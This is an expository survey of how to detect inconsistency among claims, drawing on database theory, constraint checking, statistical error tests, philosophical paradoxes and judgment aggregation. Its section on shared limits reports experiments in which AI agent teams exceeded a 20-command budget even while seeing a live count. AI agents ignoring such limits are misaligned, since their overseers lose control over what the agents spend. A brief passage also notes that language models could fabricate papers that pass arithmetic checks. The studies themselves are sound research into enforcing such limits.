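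When the pattern is acyclic, a fixed sequence of such steps always completes the deletions, however long the tables are. Ullman gives an example of a cycle of three short tables in which each deletion leaves just one more row without a match, so the deletions go around the cycle repeatedly until every table is empty. Longer tables would need more rounds, so no fixed sequence would be enough for every length.

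The same pattern matters for other kinds of data. N. N. Vorob'ev had found an equivalent condition for probability distributions in 1962, apparently unknown to Beeri and the other database researchers. *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) extended the theorem to tables of counts, which are common in trial reports. Suppose a paper gives the number of participants by clinic and age group, by age group and side effect, and by side effect and clinic. These three tables form a cycle. Deciding whether any set of participants could produce all three is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A program could search for such a set if there were three clinics and four age groups, but the search can become impractical as the tables grow. If the tables recorded only which combinations occurred, without counts, the problem would stay manageable.

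It is harder to say how often real overlaps form a tree. *Properties of acyclic database schemes*, an earlier paper by Beeri, Fagin and colleagues, suggested that a class of descriptions built around an acyclic pattern was "powerful enough to describe most any real-world body of data". But that paper was about databases, whose designers choose the columns, whereas nobody plans the overlaps when a model combines claims from a dozen documents.

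Adding a table can sometimes make a cyclic pattern acyclic. Here, a table that lists the clinic, dose and time for every patient would do so, because it contains all the columns of the other three. *Global Coherence* recommends a similar arrangement for AI agents, with a hub that holds all the shared information. The guarantee still covers only rules that have been written down. If two agents share a budget and its limit isn't among those rules, every check may pass even though their combined spending exceeds the limit.

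### Checking the whole set directly

A program can test some kinds of claims all at once, so they need no guarantee about small groups. Orderings of events are the simplest case. Suppose a report states that ethics approval came before enrolment, enrolment before the first dose, the first dose before the safety review, and the safety review before ethics approval. Any three of these claims are consistent, but all four together form a loop.

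To check a longer list, a program draws an arrow for each claim from the earlier event to the later one. It then finds an event that no arrow points to, puts it next on a timeline, removes it along with its arrows, and repeats. If it can remove every event, the timeline satisfies all the claims. If it cannot, every remaining event has an arrow pointing to it, so following the arrows backwards eventually leads to the same event twice, which reveals a loop. The running time is roughly proportional to the number of events and claims. Unlike DoveScore's check of event order, this check needs no source text, but it cannot detect an order that is consistent and wrong.

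Claims about the time between events need a little arithmetic. Suppose a patient's records contain three claims:

- Surgery took place at most 10 days after admission.
- Discharge was at most 5 days after surgery.
- Discharge was at least 20 days after admission.

The last claim also means that admission was at most −20 days after discharge. Going from admission to surgery to discharge and back to admission, the limits add up to

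10 + 5 − 20 = −5.

But the time from an event to itself is zero days, so it cannot be at most −5. A set of such claims is inconsistent exactly when the bounds around some loop add up to a negative number.

A program can check for negative loops without listing every loop. It gives every event the date 0, then repeatedly goes through the claims, moving an event earlier whenever its date breaks a limit. In this example, the first round moves admission to day −20, surgery to day −10 and discharge to day −5. Each later round moves all three another five days back. If there is no negative loop, the dates stop changing in fewer rounds than there are events, and they then satisfy every claim. If they are still changing after that, the claims conflict.

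Unit conversions multiply round a loop instead of adding. In an example from *Global Coherence*, three agents each record the length of the same beam in a different unit. The design agent converts metres to millimetres, the fabrication agent converts millimetres to inches, and the cost agent converts inches back to metres. The fabrication agent divides by 25 when it should divide by 25.4:

1 m → 1,000 mm → 40 in → 1.016 m.

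Each conversion looks plausible, but together they add 16 mm to the beam's recorded size. Reversible conversions are consistent exactly when converting a value around any loop returns the original value.

A large network can have an enormous number of loops, but the program only needs to test a few. It picks enough conversions to connect all the records without forming a loop, uses them to work out a value for every record, and then checks each remaining conversion against those values. A connected network of V records and E conversions needs E − V + 1 comparisons, so the beam needs one, and a network of 20 records with a conversion between every two needs 190 − 20 + 1 = 171.

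*Global Coherence* tested this method on 1,800 small problems over twenty networks. The problems used "same" and "opposite" labels, as in the ring of hospitals, and in 600 of them one label on a loop was wrong. The checks caught these shares of the errors:

| Check | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| Single records or pairs | 0% |
| All loops of up to 3 links | 18.3% |
| All loops of up to 4 links | 43.8% |
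| All loops of up to 6 links | 66.2% |
| Randomly chosen loops | 94.5% |
| One comparison for each remaining link | 100% |

Because the errors were planted, the 0% and 100% results confirm the mathematics but do not show how often such errors occur. The results for short loops are more informative. Raising the limit from three links to six multiplied the work by thirteen, and the checks still missed a third of the errors. Checking random loops, with as many comparisons as the complete method, worked well on average but caught only 76.7% of the errors on the hardest network. Comparing standard identifiers instead of the records themselves caught no errors, because it discarded the conversions that contained them.

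A loop can close even if its conversions are wrong. If the beam's inches were also converted back to metres with the factor of 25, the result would be exactly 1 m, but the length in inches would still be wrong.

When these methods find no conflict, they also produce a scenario in which every claim holds, such as a timeline or a date for each event. Anyone can then check the claims against the scenario one at a time. *Global Coherence* makes a related point about the triangle. Agents miss its inconsistency when they compare what each considers possible, but not when they must commit to actual values and compare those. For the trial report, the scenario would be a list of participants with an outcome for each person. To make the list match all four claims, someone would have to find the missing five people. Checking claims one at a time is therefore enough to establish consistency if somebody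 supplies a complete scenario, although finding one may be hard.

### Treewidth

A program can't check most claims for consistency by adding up numbers around a loop, so it may have to try combinations of values instead. The number of combinations depends mainly on how interconnected the claims are, and treewidth is a measure of this.

Suppose a hundred events each happened on some day of the same year, and each claim restricts which pairs of days are possible for one event and the next on the list. A program can list the allowed pairs for the first two events, record which days remain possible for the second, and discard the first. It then does the same for the second and third, and so on. Because it handles only two events at a time, each step involves 365², or about 133,000, combinations, and the whole chain takes about 13 million.

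If another claim links the last event to the first, the program must keep track of the first event until the end. It then handles three events at a time, and the total rises to nearly 5 billion combinations. Even with only five events, the program may have to consider all five together if claims link every pair. That means 365⁵, or about 6.5 trillion, combinations.

The treewidth is one less than the largest number of unknowns that the program must handle together, when it works through the claims in the best tree-like order. It is 1 for the chain, 2 for the ring and 4 for the five tangled events. If there are n unknowns with d possible values each, and the treewidth is w, the work is roughly

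n × dʷ⁺¹.

The computation required grows in proportion to the number of unknowns, but each increase of one in treewidth multiplies it by d. This is why *Global Coherence* warns that five closely connected agents can be harder to keep consistent than a hundred in a pipeline. Under standard assumptions about computation, no general method can avoid most of this growth.

Some kinds of claim can still be easy to check at any treewidth. If the five events are linked only by limits on the days between them, the method for negative loops takes a handful of steps. So it may help to identify the kinds of claim in a report before considering how densely they are connected. He and colleagues suggest that claims grouped by document, person or event may overlap in limited ways, which would keep the treewidth low, but they do not claim that real text meets this condition exactly.

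### Why repair is harder

Finding a conflict is often much easier than finding the smallest repair. In the earlier example of hospitals with two possible doses, suppose each claim is that two hospitals gave different doses. To test consistency, a program assigns the low dose to one hospital, the high dose to every hospital that shares a claim with it, the low dose to the hospitals that share claims with those, and so on until it finishes or reaches a contradiction.

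Finding the smallest repair requires dividing the hospitals into a low-dose group and a high-dose group so that as many claims as possible link hospitals in different groups. The repair then deletes the claims that link hospitals in the same group. With four hospitals and a "different" claim for every pair, the best division is two and two. It satisfies four of the six claims, so the smallest repair deletes two. Computer scientists call the general problem Max-Cut. It is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

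He and colleagues describe the same difficulty for claims of any kind. To restore consistency by deletion, at least one claim must be removed from every minimal inconsistent set, or conflict, and finding the fewest claims to delete is also NP-hard. A simple shortcut is to keep deleting whichever claim appears in the most remaining conflicts. For m known conflicts, this deletes at most 1 + ln m times as many claims as necessary, which is about four times as many for 20 conflicts. He and colleagues use this shortcut in a system that relies on a language model to find the conflicts.

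Exact repair is practical in some cases, such as when the conflicts have low treewidth or when a network of "same" and "different" claims can be drawn without lines crossing. A checker can also avoid searching for a repair by testing each claim as it arrives and rejecting any that creates a conflict. This takes little computation, but it keeps the earlier claims even if the later one is true.

### Hidden collisions between vocabularies

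The ontology studies in *Global Coherence* give some idea of how often such conflicts occur outside constructed examples. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that lists the kinds of thing in a subject and how they are related. In a long-running public evaluation, matching programs link equivalent terms across seven ontologies about academic conferences. Each program compares the ontologies in pairs, so nothing ensures that its links fit together. A chain of "same as" links can start at one term in an ontology, pass through other ontologies, and end at a different term in the first. In 2025, for example, five programs produced chains that equated "Author" with "Author of paper" within a single ontology.

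*Global Coherence* counted only those collisions that no comparison of two ontologies could reveal. They appeared in the output of five of the seven programs from 2025. In a replication on outputs from 2018 to 2024, they appeared in 23 of 45 networks, including at least one from each year. Checking every group of three ontologies would have caught 78% of the 2025 collisions.

These figures depend on a rule that two terms in one ontology must mean different things. A collision is therefore a warning sign, not a logical contradiction, and some may be harmless. But there is evidence that many reflect real mistakes. In the 2025 outputs, 41.7% of the links on colliding chains were missing from a reference list compiled by experts, compared with 27.0% of other links. The list is incomplete, so a missing link is not necessarily wrong.

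A further experiment tested whether AI agents create collisions when they divide the work. It used 40 tasks with a hidden conflict among the candidate links, taken from the real outputs, and 20 tasks without one. The agents had to decide which links to keep. Scores are the average F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards keeping correct links and rejecting wrong ones:

| Arrangement | Conflicts left in 40 tasks | F1 |
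|---|---|---|
| One agent sees all the links | 0 | 0.803 |
| One agent for each pair of ontologies | 9 | 0.796 |
| The same, with a pairwise check | 9 | 0.796 |
| The same, with a check of the whole network | 0 | 0.774 |

All the agents used the same model, GPT-6 Sol. A single agent with a full view resolved every conflict without help, so dividing the work introduced the problem. The pairwise check found none of the nine remaining conflicts, while the whole-network check found all of them and raised no false alarms on the tasks without a conflict.

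The repair caused the fall in F1. For each conflict, the system notified every agent responsible for a link on the chain, and each agent deleted its own link. The agents removed 47 links to resolve nine conflicts, when deleting one well-chosen link per conflict would have been enough.

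## Database rules that span several records

All the guarantees about small groups, trees and loops depend on someone having written down how the claims relate. Database designers have been doing this the longest. They state in advance the rules that stored records must satisfy together, called integrity constraints, and the software rejects any change that would break one.

Wijsen (2019), in *Foundations of Query Answering on Inconsistent Databases*, defines the common kinds. The simplest is a key, a column whose value identifies a record, so that no two records may share it. If the participant number is a key, these two rows break the rule:

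| Participant | Age |
|---|---|
| 17 | 42 |
| 17 | 51 |

A functional dependency means that the value in one column fixes the value in another. If each clinic is in one city, rows with the same clinic must have the same city, even when they describe different people:

| Participant | Clinic | City |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | North | Oslo |
| 18 | North | Bergen |

A foreign key links two tables. For example, every participant number in a table of side effects must also appear in the main table of participants. If the trial numbered its participants from 1 to 120, the last row here breaks the rule:

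| Participant | Side effect |
|---|---|
| 17 | Headache |
| 131 | Nausea |

Pairwise checks find every violation of a key or a functional dependency, because each violation involves two records. They don't work for foreign keys, where the problem is a missing record. A program has to search the whole main table before it can conclude that participant 131 isn't there.

A denial constraint describes a combination of records that must never occur. Keys and functional dependencies are special cases, but a denial constraint can also cover three or more records, which the trial report requires.

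### The trial report as a table

Three of the report's four claims become records:

| Trial | Group | People |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Enrolled | 120 |
| T1 | Completed | 85 |
| T1 | Dropped out | 30 |

The remaining claim, that everyone who enrolled either completed the trial or dropped out, becomes the rule:

No trial may have records of *e* people enrolled, *c* completed and *d* dropped out where *c* + *d* ≠ *e*.

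Wijsen's denial constraints only test whether values are equal, so the addition extends them slightly. A database with this rule would accept whichever two records arrived first and reject the third.

Any violation of a denial constraint about three records can be found in a group of at most three records. So for a fixed list of denial constraints, checking every group up to a certain size is enough to find all violations, although no such size exists for claims in general.

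Ordinary database software may not support the rule in this form. In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) list the rules that such software typically offers: keys, other uniqueness rules, foreign keys and checks on a single row. A designer can work around this by storing each trial in one row, with columns for the numbers of people who enrolled, completed the trial and dropped out, so that the rule concerns only one record.

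### When valid changes combine into an invalid state

Checking each change against the rules would be enough if changes happened one at a time. But a busy database handles many transactions at once, each a group of reads and writes that succeed or fail together. To avoid delays, many databases let each transaction work from a snapshot of the data as they were when the transaction began. Two overlapping transactions can't both change the same record, but they can change different ones.

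Ports and Grittner (2012), in *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL*, explain the danger with an example adapted from *Serializable Isolation for Snapshot Databases*, by Cahill, Röhm and Fekete (2008). A hospital must always have at least one doctor on call. Alice and Bob are both on call, and both want to sign off. Each starts a transaction that counts the doctors on call and signs one off if there are at least two:

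| Step | Alice's transaction | Bob's transaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts two doctors | |
| 2 | | Counts two doctors |
| 3 | Signs Alice off | |
| 4 | | Signs Bob off |

Now nobody is on call. If the transactions had run one after the other, the later one would have counted only one doctor and stopped. The database did not detect a clash because Alice and Bob each changed only their own record. This error is called write skew.

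Some of these errors require three transactions. In another example from Ports and Grittner, one transaction looks up the current batch number and files a receipt under it, another closes the batch, and a third reports the batch's total. If the filing starts before the batch closes but finishes after the report has read the receipts, the total leaves out the receipt. A consistent order would require the filing to come before the closing, the closing before the report, and the report before the filing, which is a loop like the one in the timeline of ethics approval and doses. Without the report, the other two transactions fit into a consistent order, so even a transaction that only reads data can be essential to a conflict.

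The Wisconsin court system was one reason that PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, added protection against these errors. The courts had hundreds of tables and more than 20 programmers writing new queries, so it wasn't feasible to check by hand how all the transactions might interact. PostgreSQL's solution, based on the method of Cahill and colleagues, looks for a pattern of dependencies that occurs in every such error and cancels one of the transactions so that it can run again. It sometimes cancels a harmless transaction, but in Ports and Grittner's tests the protection reduced performance by less than 7%.

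Some databases don't offer this protection. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) describes an Amazon database that uses only snapshots, and explains that write skew limits which business rules its transactions can enforce. Customers can work around this by designing tables so that any transactions that might together break a rule must change the same record. For example, the hospital could keep a single record of the number of doctors on call. Alice's and Bob's transactions would then both try to change that record, and the database would cancel one of them.

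### When independent checks are safe

Making transactions wait for each other can be slow. Bailis and colleagues estimated that if servers in Virginia and Oregon had to agree on every change to the same data, they could make only about 12 changes a second. So the researchers looked for a way to tell which rules need this agreement.

Bailis and colleagues defined a property called invariant confluence. Suppose two copies of a database start from the same valid state, each accepts any change that keeps its own data valid, and the two later merge. A rule and a set of possible changes are invariant confluent if the merged data are always valid. Bailis and colleagues proved that the copies can check their changes independently and still end up with the same valid data if and only if this property holds.

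The answer depends on the kind of change as well as the rule:

| Rule | Change | Are independent checks safe? |
|---|---|---|
| No surname is blank | Any | Yes |
| ID numbers are unique | Add a person with a particular number | No, both copies may use the same number |
| ID numbers are unique | Add a person with any free number | Yes, if each copy has its own range |
| Every side effect belongs to a listed participant | Add records | Yes |
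| Every side effect belongs to a listed participant | Delete a participant | No, the other copy may be adding a side effect for that person |
| A total stays above a minimum | Increase the total | Yes |
| A total stays below a maximum | Increase the total | No |

The same reasoning applies when several AI agents draft parts of one report. If they only add material, each can check independently that every source it cites is in the bibliography, but they can't enforce a limit on the length of the whole report this way.

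Independent checks are often enough. In a standard benchmark for order-processing systems, ten of the twelve rules were invariant confluent, so transactions could be checked against them separately. In every unsafe case Bailis and colleagues found, two transactions were enough to produce an invalid state, though they could not rule out unusual cases that need more. Comparing pairs of possible changes may therefore reveal a danger that comparing pairs of records would miss.

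### A shared limit for AI agents

A shared spending limit is not invariant confluent, as in the earlier example of two agents who each spend 6 from a budget of 10. One common fix is to check at commit, where software keeps the total and tests each expense just before it takes effect. The other is to split the limit into quotas, so that each agent needs to check only its own spending. Quotas are simple but less flexible, because one agent can't use what another leaves unspent.

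*Global Coherence* tested both fixes on TeamBench, a benchmark in which a planner, an executor and a verifier have different permissions. One task allowed the whole team 20 command runs. All the agents used GPT-6 Sol, and each arrangement had five runs:

| Arrangement | Runs that exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Team sees a live count | 4 of 5 |
| Software refuses commands after the 20th | 0 of 5 |
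| Quotas of 14 for the executor and 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 |

Ordinary teams ran 57–72 commands. Seeing the live count lowered the median from 70 to 29, still well over the limit of 20. When the software enforced the limit, every run stopped at exactly 20 commands, and the software refused between 1 and 32 attempts per run. Enforcement did not seem to hurt the work. The average score for partial progress was 0.874 with enforcement and 0.860 for ordinary teams. Teams with quotas scored 0.960, but the comparison isn't quite fair because they did not have to pass the sign-off check that teams with enforcement did.

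The zeros are unsurprising because the software made it impossible to exceed the limit. It is more informative that showing agents the total did not reliably stop them, although five runs of one task with one model can't show how common this is. These failures may not have been write skew, which requires out-of-date information. An agent that sees that the team has used all 20 commands and tries another is ignoring the limit. Software can prevent both problems by refusing the command.

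### What survives every repair

A database may contain conflicts that its rules did not prevent, and people may need answers before anyone can find out which records are wrong. *Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases* (Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki, 1999) proposed a method called consistent query answering, which gives only the answers that hold in every minimal repair of the database, rather than choosing one repair.

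Wijsen gives the example of a table of suppliers. One record gives supplier S2 a status of 10 and another gives it 15, while supplier S1 has a status of 20. Deleting either S2 record resolves the conflict. We can't tell S2's exact status, but it is lower than S1's whichever record we delete, so we can trust that comparison.

For the trial report, it is more useful to change a figure than to delete it. Lopatenko and Bertossi (2016), in *Complexity of Consistent Query Answering in Databases under Cardinality-Based and Incremental Repair Semantics*, include repairs of this kind among the three main types that researchers have studied. If we treat the rule as true and change as few figures as possible, there are three repairs:

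| Figure changed | Enrolled | Completed | Dropped out | Share who completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 115 | 85 | 30 | 73.9% |
| Completed | 120 | 90 | 30 | 75.0% |
| Dropped out | 120 | 85 | 35 | 70.8% |

Each of the three original figures changes in at least one repair. But in every repair, at least 115 people enrolled, at least 85 completed the trial, and the completion rate was between 70% and 75%. Someone who only wants to know whether most participants finished can therefore get an answer before the conflict is resolved. These statements also hold if all three figures are correct and the rule is wrong, because 85 out of 120 is 70.8%.

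The method assumes that the real error is minimal. If 115 people actually enrolled, 75 completed the trial and 40 dropped out, then all three original figures were wrong, and the true completion rate would be 65%, which is outside the range.

The answers also depend on what "minimal" means. Suppose each participant should receive one kit of medicine, and each kit should go to one participant, but the records are:

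| Participant | Kit |
|---|---|
| 17 | A |
| 18 | A |
| 18 | B |

Deleting the middle record resolves both conflicts, and so does deleting the other two. Under the most common definition, both repairs are minimal because neither deletes everything that the other deletes, so no record survives every repair. If we count only the repair with the fewest deletions, we delete the middle record and keep the other two. Wijsen also describes methods that use preferences. If we trust the middle record more than either of the others, perhaps because it comes from the pharmacy, such a method keeps it and deletes the other two.

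Even when the only rules are keys, computing the surviving answers is coNP-complete for some questions that combine tables, so no known method is fast in every case. For other questions, software can rewrite the query so that an ordinary database search returns the surviving answers without listing any repairs.

### GRIM and statcheck

The rule for the trial report works only for trials in which every participant has either finished or dropped out. But some rules of arithmetic apply to published research on almost any subject, so a program can check thousands of papers without anyone writing rules for each one.

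*The GRIM Test*, by Brown and Heathers (2017), checks whether a reported average is possible. Suppose a paper gives an average of 5.19 for 28 whole-number answers. The answers must add up to a whole number, but

145 ÷ 28 = 5.18 and 146 ÷ 28 = 5.21,

so no total gives 5.19. As in the trial report, the conflict depends on all the claims together. If one person had skipped the question, 27 answers adding up to 140 would average 5.19. If fractions were allowed, 28 answers could average 5.19 too.

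The test is only useful for small samples. Possible averages for *N* whole-number answers are 1/*N* apart, so with 100 or more answers, any average rounded to two decimal places is possible. The test could not detect an error in such an average for the 120 people in our trial. Brown and Heathers looked at 260 psychology articles and could apply the test to 71. Of these, 36 seemed to contain at least one impossible average, and 16 contained several.

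Another program, statcheck, checks p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Psychology papers usually report it alongside a test statistic and its degrees of freedom, a number related to the sample size. Together these determine the p-value, so statcheck recalculates it and compares the result with the reported value.

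The comparison has to allow for rounding. For example, a *t* statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.055, which seems to contradict a reported p-value below 0.05. But the unrounded statistic could have been as high as 2.05, which would give 0.0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight journals and found results it could read in 16,695 of them. Half of these contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight contained an inconsistency that changed whether a result counted as statistically significant. These more serious errors were more common among results reported as significant, which may reflect a bias towards positive findings. Without the original data, readers often cannot tell whether the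 p-value, the statistic or the degrees of freedom is wrong.

statcheck also makes mistakes. Nuijten and colleagues compared it with an earlier check of 49 articles by hand, and found that it had read only 67.5% of the results. It mostly missed results in tables and results with an extra number in the middle. It marked 7.2% of the results it read as inconsistent, while the human checkers had marked 4.3% of theirs. Much of the difference was due to p-values reported as .000, which statcheck counted as errors because a p-value can't be exactly zero. It also ignored the corrections that researchers make when they run many tests.

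Language models can help with the reading. Manusights, which sells manuscript checks, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to extract the numbers from a results section, then ordinary code to run GRIM and recalculate the p-values. Metacheck, an open-source tool, can run the code that researchers share with a paper to see whether it reproduces the published results. This check needs no AI, though a language model can help work out which files belong to which study (Lakens, 2026, *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck*).

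These tests are less informative about AI-written papers. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) notes that GRIM and statcheck were not designed for papers that a language model could invent entirely, including the tables. An average calculated correctly from 28 invented answers would pass GRIM, and a p-value copied from the wrong experiment would pass statcheck if its test statistic and degrees of freedom were copied with it.

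### What the rules miss

Even a perfectly enforced rule may be the wrong one. In the first 27 TeamBench runs, software meant to hold teams to a budget of 20 shell commands made no difference because it tracked an internal ledger instead of the commands, and the teams ran 22–67. *Global Coherence* reports that the researchers discovered this only after the runs had been scored. A rule can also reject correct data, as the one for the trial report would if five participants were still taking the drug.

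Rules also miss any conflict that nobody foresaw. Bailis and colleagues advise people who can't state all their rules to make transactions behave as if they ran one at a time. This would have kept a doctor on call even if nobody had given the database that rule, because each transaction checked it. Running transactions this way doesn't help with the trial report, because its figures conflict in whatever order they arrive.

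A program must also turn prose into a table before it can apply any rules. Mistakes at this stage can create or hide conflicts, as can mistakes in translating claims into logic. If the program records the March completions and June dropouts without their dates, the rule will report an error even though both figures are correct. If it misreads the 30 dropouts as 35, the rule will miss the real conflict.

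An arithmetic check can also miss copying errors. *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results* reports that Nuijten and colleagues' study covered 39,717 articles, of which 16,695, or 42%, had results that statcheck could read. The study actually covered 30,717 articles, so the share was 54%. Someone apparently miscopied one digit and then calculated the percentage from the wrong total. The three figures are consistent with each other, so a rule that compares them finds no error, but checking the total against the original paper would reveal it.

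## Probabilities and majority votes that do not fit together

Someone checking ordinary text often has only a probability that a claim is true, or a split vote from several judges, rather than a definite answer such as whether a database contains a record. Turning these into a list of accepted claims can create conflicts, even when the probabilities are accurate and every judge is consistent.

### Accepting claims above a threshold

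Suppose a checker accepts any claim that is at least 99% likely to be true, and a report has 100 claims that each just meet this standard. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so the report probably contains an error. Without independence, the chance could be anything from 0 to 99%. It is 99% if the claims are always true or false together, and 0 if exactly one of them must be false.

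The philosopher Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, describes a case where one claim must be false. A fair lottery has 100 tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 99% chance of losing, so the checker accepts, for each ticket, that it will lose. Together these 100 claims imply that no ticket will win, but the checker also knows that one will. The 101 claims form a minimal inconsistent set. Raising the probability required for acceptance doesn't help, as *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) explains, because the same problem arises at any threshold below certainty if the lottery is large enough.

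In the preface paradox, from Makinson's *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965), an author believes every statement in a new book. But readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes that at least one statement in this one is false. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet each seems reasonable. Makinson tentatively answers that each belief is rational but the set as a whole is not. He admits that this is "perhaps unwelcome", since the author would then have to change some beliefs, and he doesn't say which.

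Philosophers disagree about whether the claims a rational person accepts must be jointly consistent. Those who think they need not be can keep the threshold and give up the rule that anyone who accepts two claims must also accept their combination. The chance that two particular tickets both lose is 98%, which is below the threshold. *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) argues that the paradox is then "not deadly". We can answer no when asked whether a particular ticket will win, and say that we don't know and give the probability when asked whether two tickets will both lose. According to *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, the drawback is that the results may depend too much on wording, because we would accept two claims in separate sentences but reject the same claims joined by "and". This matters for factored verification because the choice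 of how finely to split a sentence is partly arbitrary.

Those who insist on consistency need another condition besides high probability, and each proposal has a cost:

- Isaac Levi considered only claims that are consistent with those already accepted. If high probability were enough for such claims, we could accept that tickets 1 to 99 will lose. But we would then have to conclude that ticket 100 will win, which has a 1% chance.
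- Keith Lehrer required a claim to be more probable than any alternative. In a fair lottery all the tickets tie, so we accept nothing about them. *Probabilistic Acceptance* replies with a biased lottery, in which slight differences between the tickets break the ties.
- John Pollock wanted to reject the claims about the lottery tickets but keep those in the author's book. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) argues that his rule in fact rejects every claim that is less than certain.

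For checking reports, it seems more practical to keep the probabilities and calculate how likely a particular conclusion is. If a conclusion follows from five claims that are each 99% likely, it is at least 95% likely, because the chances of error add up to at most 5%. This holds even if the claims are not independent. But for a conclusion that needs all 100 claims, the same calculation guarantees nothing. Even with independent claims, each would have to be about 99.95% likely for the whole report to have a 95% chance of being right. (Weighted inference, which some logic-based checkers use, takes account of how the claims depend on each other.)

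### Majority votes

Using several judges doesn't remove the problem. Suppose three judges read the evidence on a drug and vote on whether it reduces pain, whether it improves sleep, and whether it does both:

| | Reduces pain | Improves sleep | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each benefit and a majority denies that the drug has both. Legal scholars first noticed this problem, called the discursive dilemma, in courts, where most judges may find that a contract was valid and most that the defendant breached it, while only a minority find both and hold the defendant liable.

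Another voting rule might seem to solve this, but List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule can satisfy all of these conditions when the claims include *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" and "not both":

- The rule works for any combination of views, as long as each judge's own views are complete, consistent and include everything that follows from them.
- It treats all judges alike.
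- It treats all claims alike, so the verdict on a claim depends only on who accepts that claim.
- The panel's verdicts are also complete, consistent and include everything that follows from them.

The votes on the drug show why. "It reduces pain", "it improves sleep" and "it does not do both" each have two supporters, so a rule that treats all judges and all claims alike must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the panel rejects all three, then by rejecting "it does not do both" it must accept that the drug does both, and therefore that it reduces pain, which the panel has also rejected.

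List and Pettit describe several solutions, each of which gives up one of the conditions. A panel could let one judge decide, perhaps only when the votes conflict. It could also vote on the two separate benefits and work out from those votes whether the drug does both. This panel would conclude that it does, against the view of two of its three judges. Judges may also disagree about which claims to treat as premises.

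The problem does not arise if the judges on an odd-sized panel can be lined up so that, for every claim, all its supporters are on one side of all its opponents. The middle judge is then always in the majority, so the majority's verdicts match that judge's and are consistent. List and Pettit suggest that discussion might bring judges' views closer to this pattern, but nothing guarantees it.

The panel can also require a larger majority. With *k* claims, it accepts only those supported by more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the judges. Fewer than 1/*k* of the judges then oppose any accepted claim, so even if different judges oppose each one, at least one judge accepts them all. Since that judge is consistent, the accepted claims are too. For the four trial claims, the panel needs more than three quarters, so three judges must be unanimous. For a report with 100 claims, it needs more than 99%, which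 may leave many claims undecided.

The same reasoning shows that the size of the largest possible conflict matters more than the number of claims. If no minimal inconsistent set has more than *m* claims, support from more than (*m* − 1)/*m* of the judges is enough. A simple majority is therefore safe when conflicts involve only two claims, because any two majorities share at least one judge. *Judgment aggregation in non-classical logics* (2017) adds that richer logical languages don't help if they keep all of classical logic, because a set inconsistent in classical logic stays inconsistent.

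Numbers can go wrong in the same way. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, imagine three experts who estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. GDP must equal the other two multiplied together, and each expert's figures satisfy this rule:

| | Productivity (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
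| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | 3,016 |

Multiplying the experts' median productivity by their median workforce gives a GDP of 2,756 billion, but their median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion. With averages, the two figures are 3,090 billion and 3,016 billion. Dietrich and List prove an impossibility theorem for cases like this, where a minimal inconsistent set contains more than two judgments. One way to restore consistency is to choose the consistent set of figures that is closest overall to the experts' estimates. The panel's GDP figure then also depends on the experts' estimates of workforce and productivity, so an expert may be able to shift it by misreporting those. No expert can pull a simple median towards their own view by misreporting, which is one reason to use it despite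 the inconsistencies.

### Panels of model judges

Claim-by-claim voting can also hide a conflict that every judge has noticed. Suppose three language models each see that the figures in the trial report do not add up, but each blames a different figure:

| Claim | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 people enrolled | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 85 completed the trial | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept |
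| 30 dropped out | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Everyone did one or the other | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |

The panel accepts the whole report, although no individual judge does. A separate vote on whether the four claims fit together would preserve the warning, because every judge would vote no.

Adding judges would help if their errors were independent. Dietrich and List prove that the median then becomes more accurate as the panel grows, provided that each judge has a less than 50% chance of overestimating and a less than 50% chance of underestimating. The chance of an inconsistency falls towards zero, because the true figures are consistent. But the errors of language models are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions from each of three datasets about what follows from a short text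 or best explains it. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli treated the most common answer as correct.

If *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the effective number of independent votes among *n* judges is

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

On the main dataset *r* was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72% of the questions, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

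The best single judge did about as well as the panel on this dataset and better on the other two. However, Kohli picked that judge using the correct answers, which nobody has when checking a new report. The panel also included some fairly old models, such as GPT-4o. The questions were not logically linked, so the study doesn't measure how often majority votes conflict. Shared errors probably make such conflicts rarer, because judges who make the same mistakes cast similar votes. But then the consistency of their verdicts is weaker evidence that they are true.

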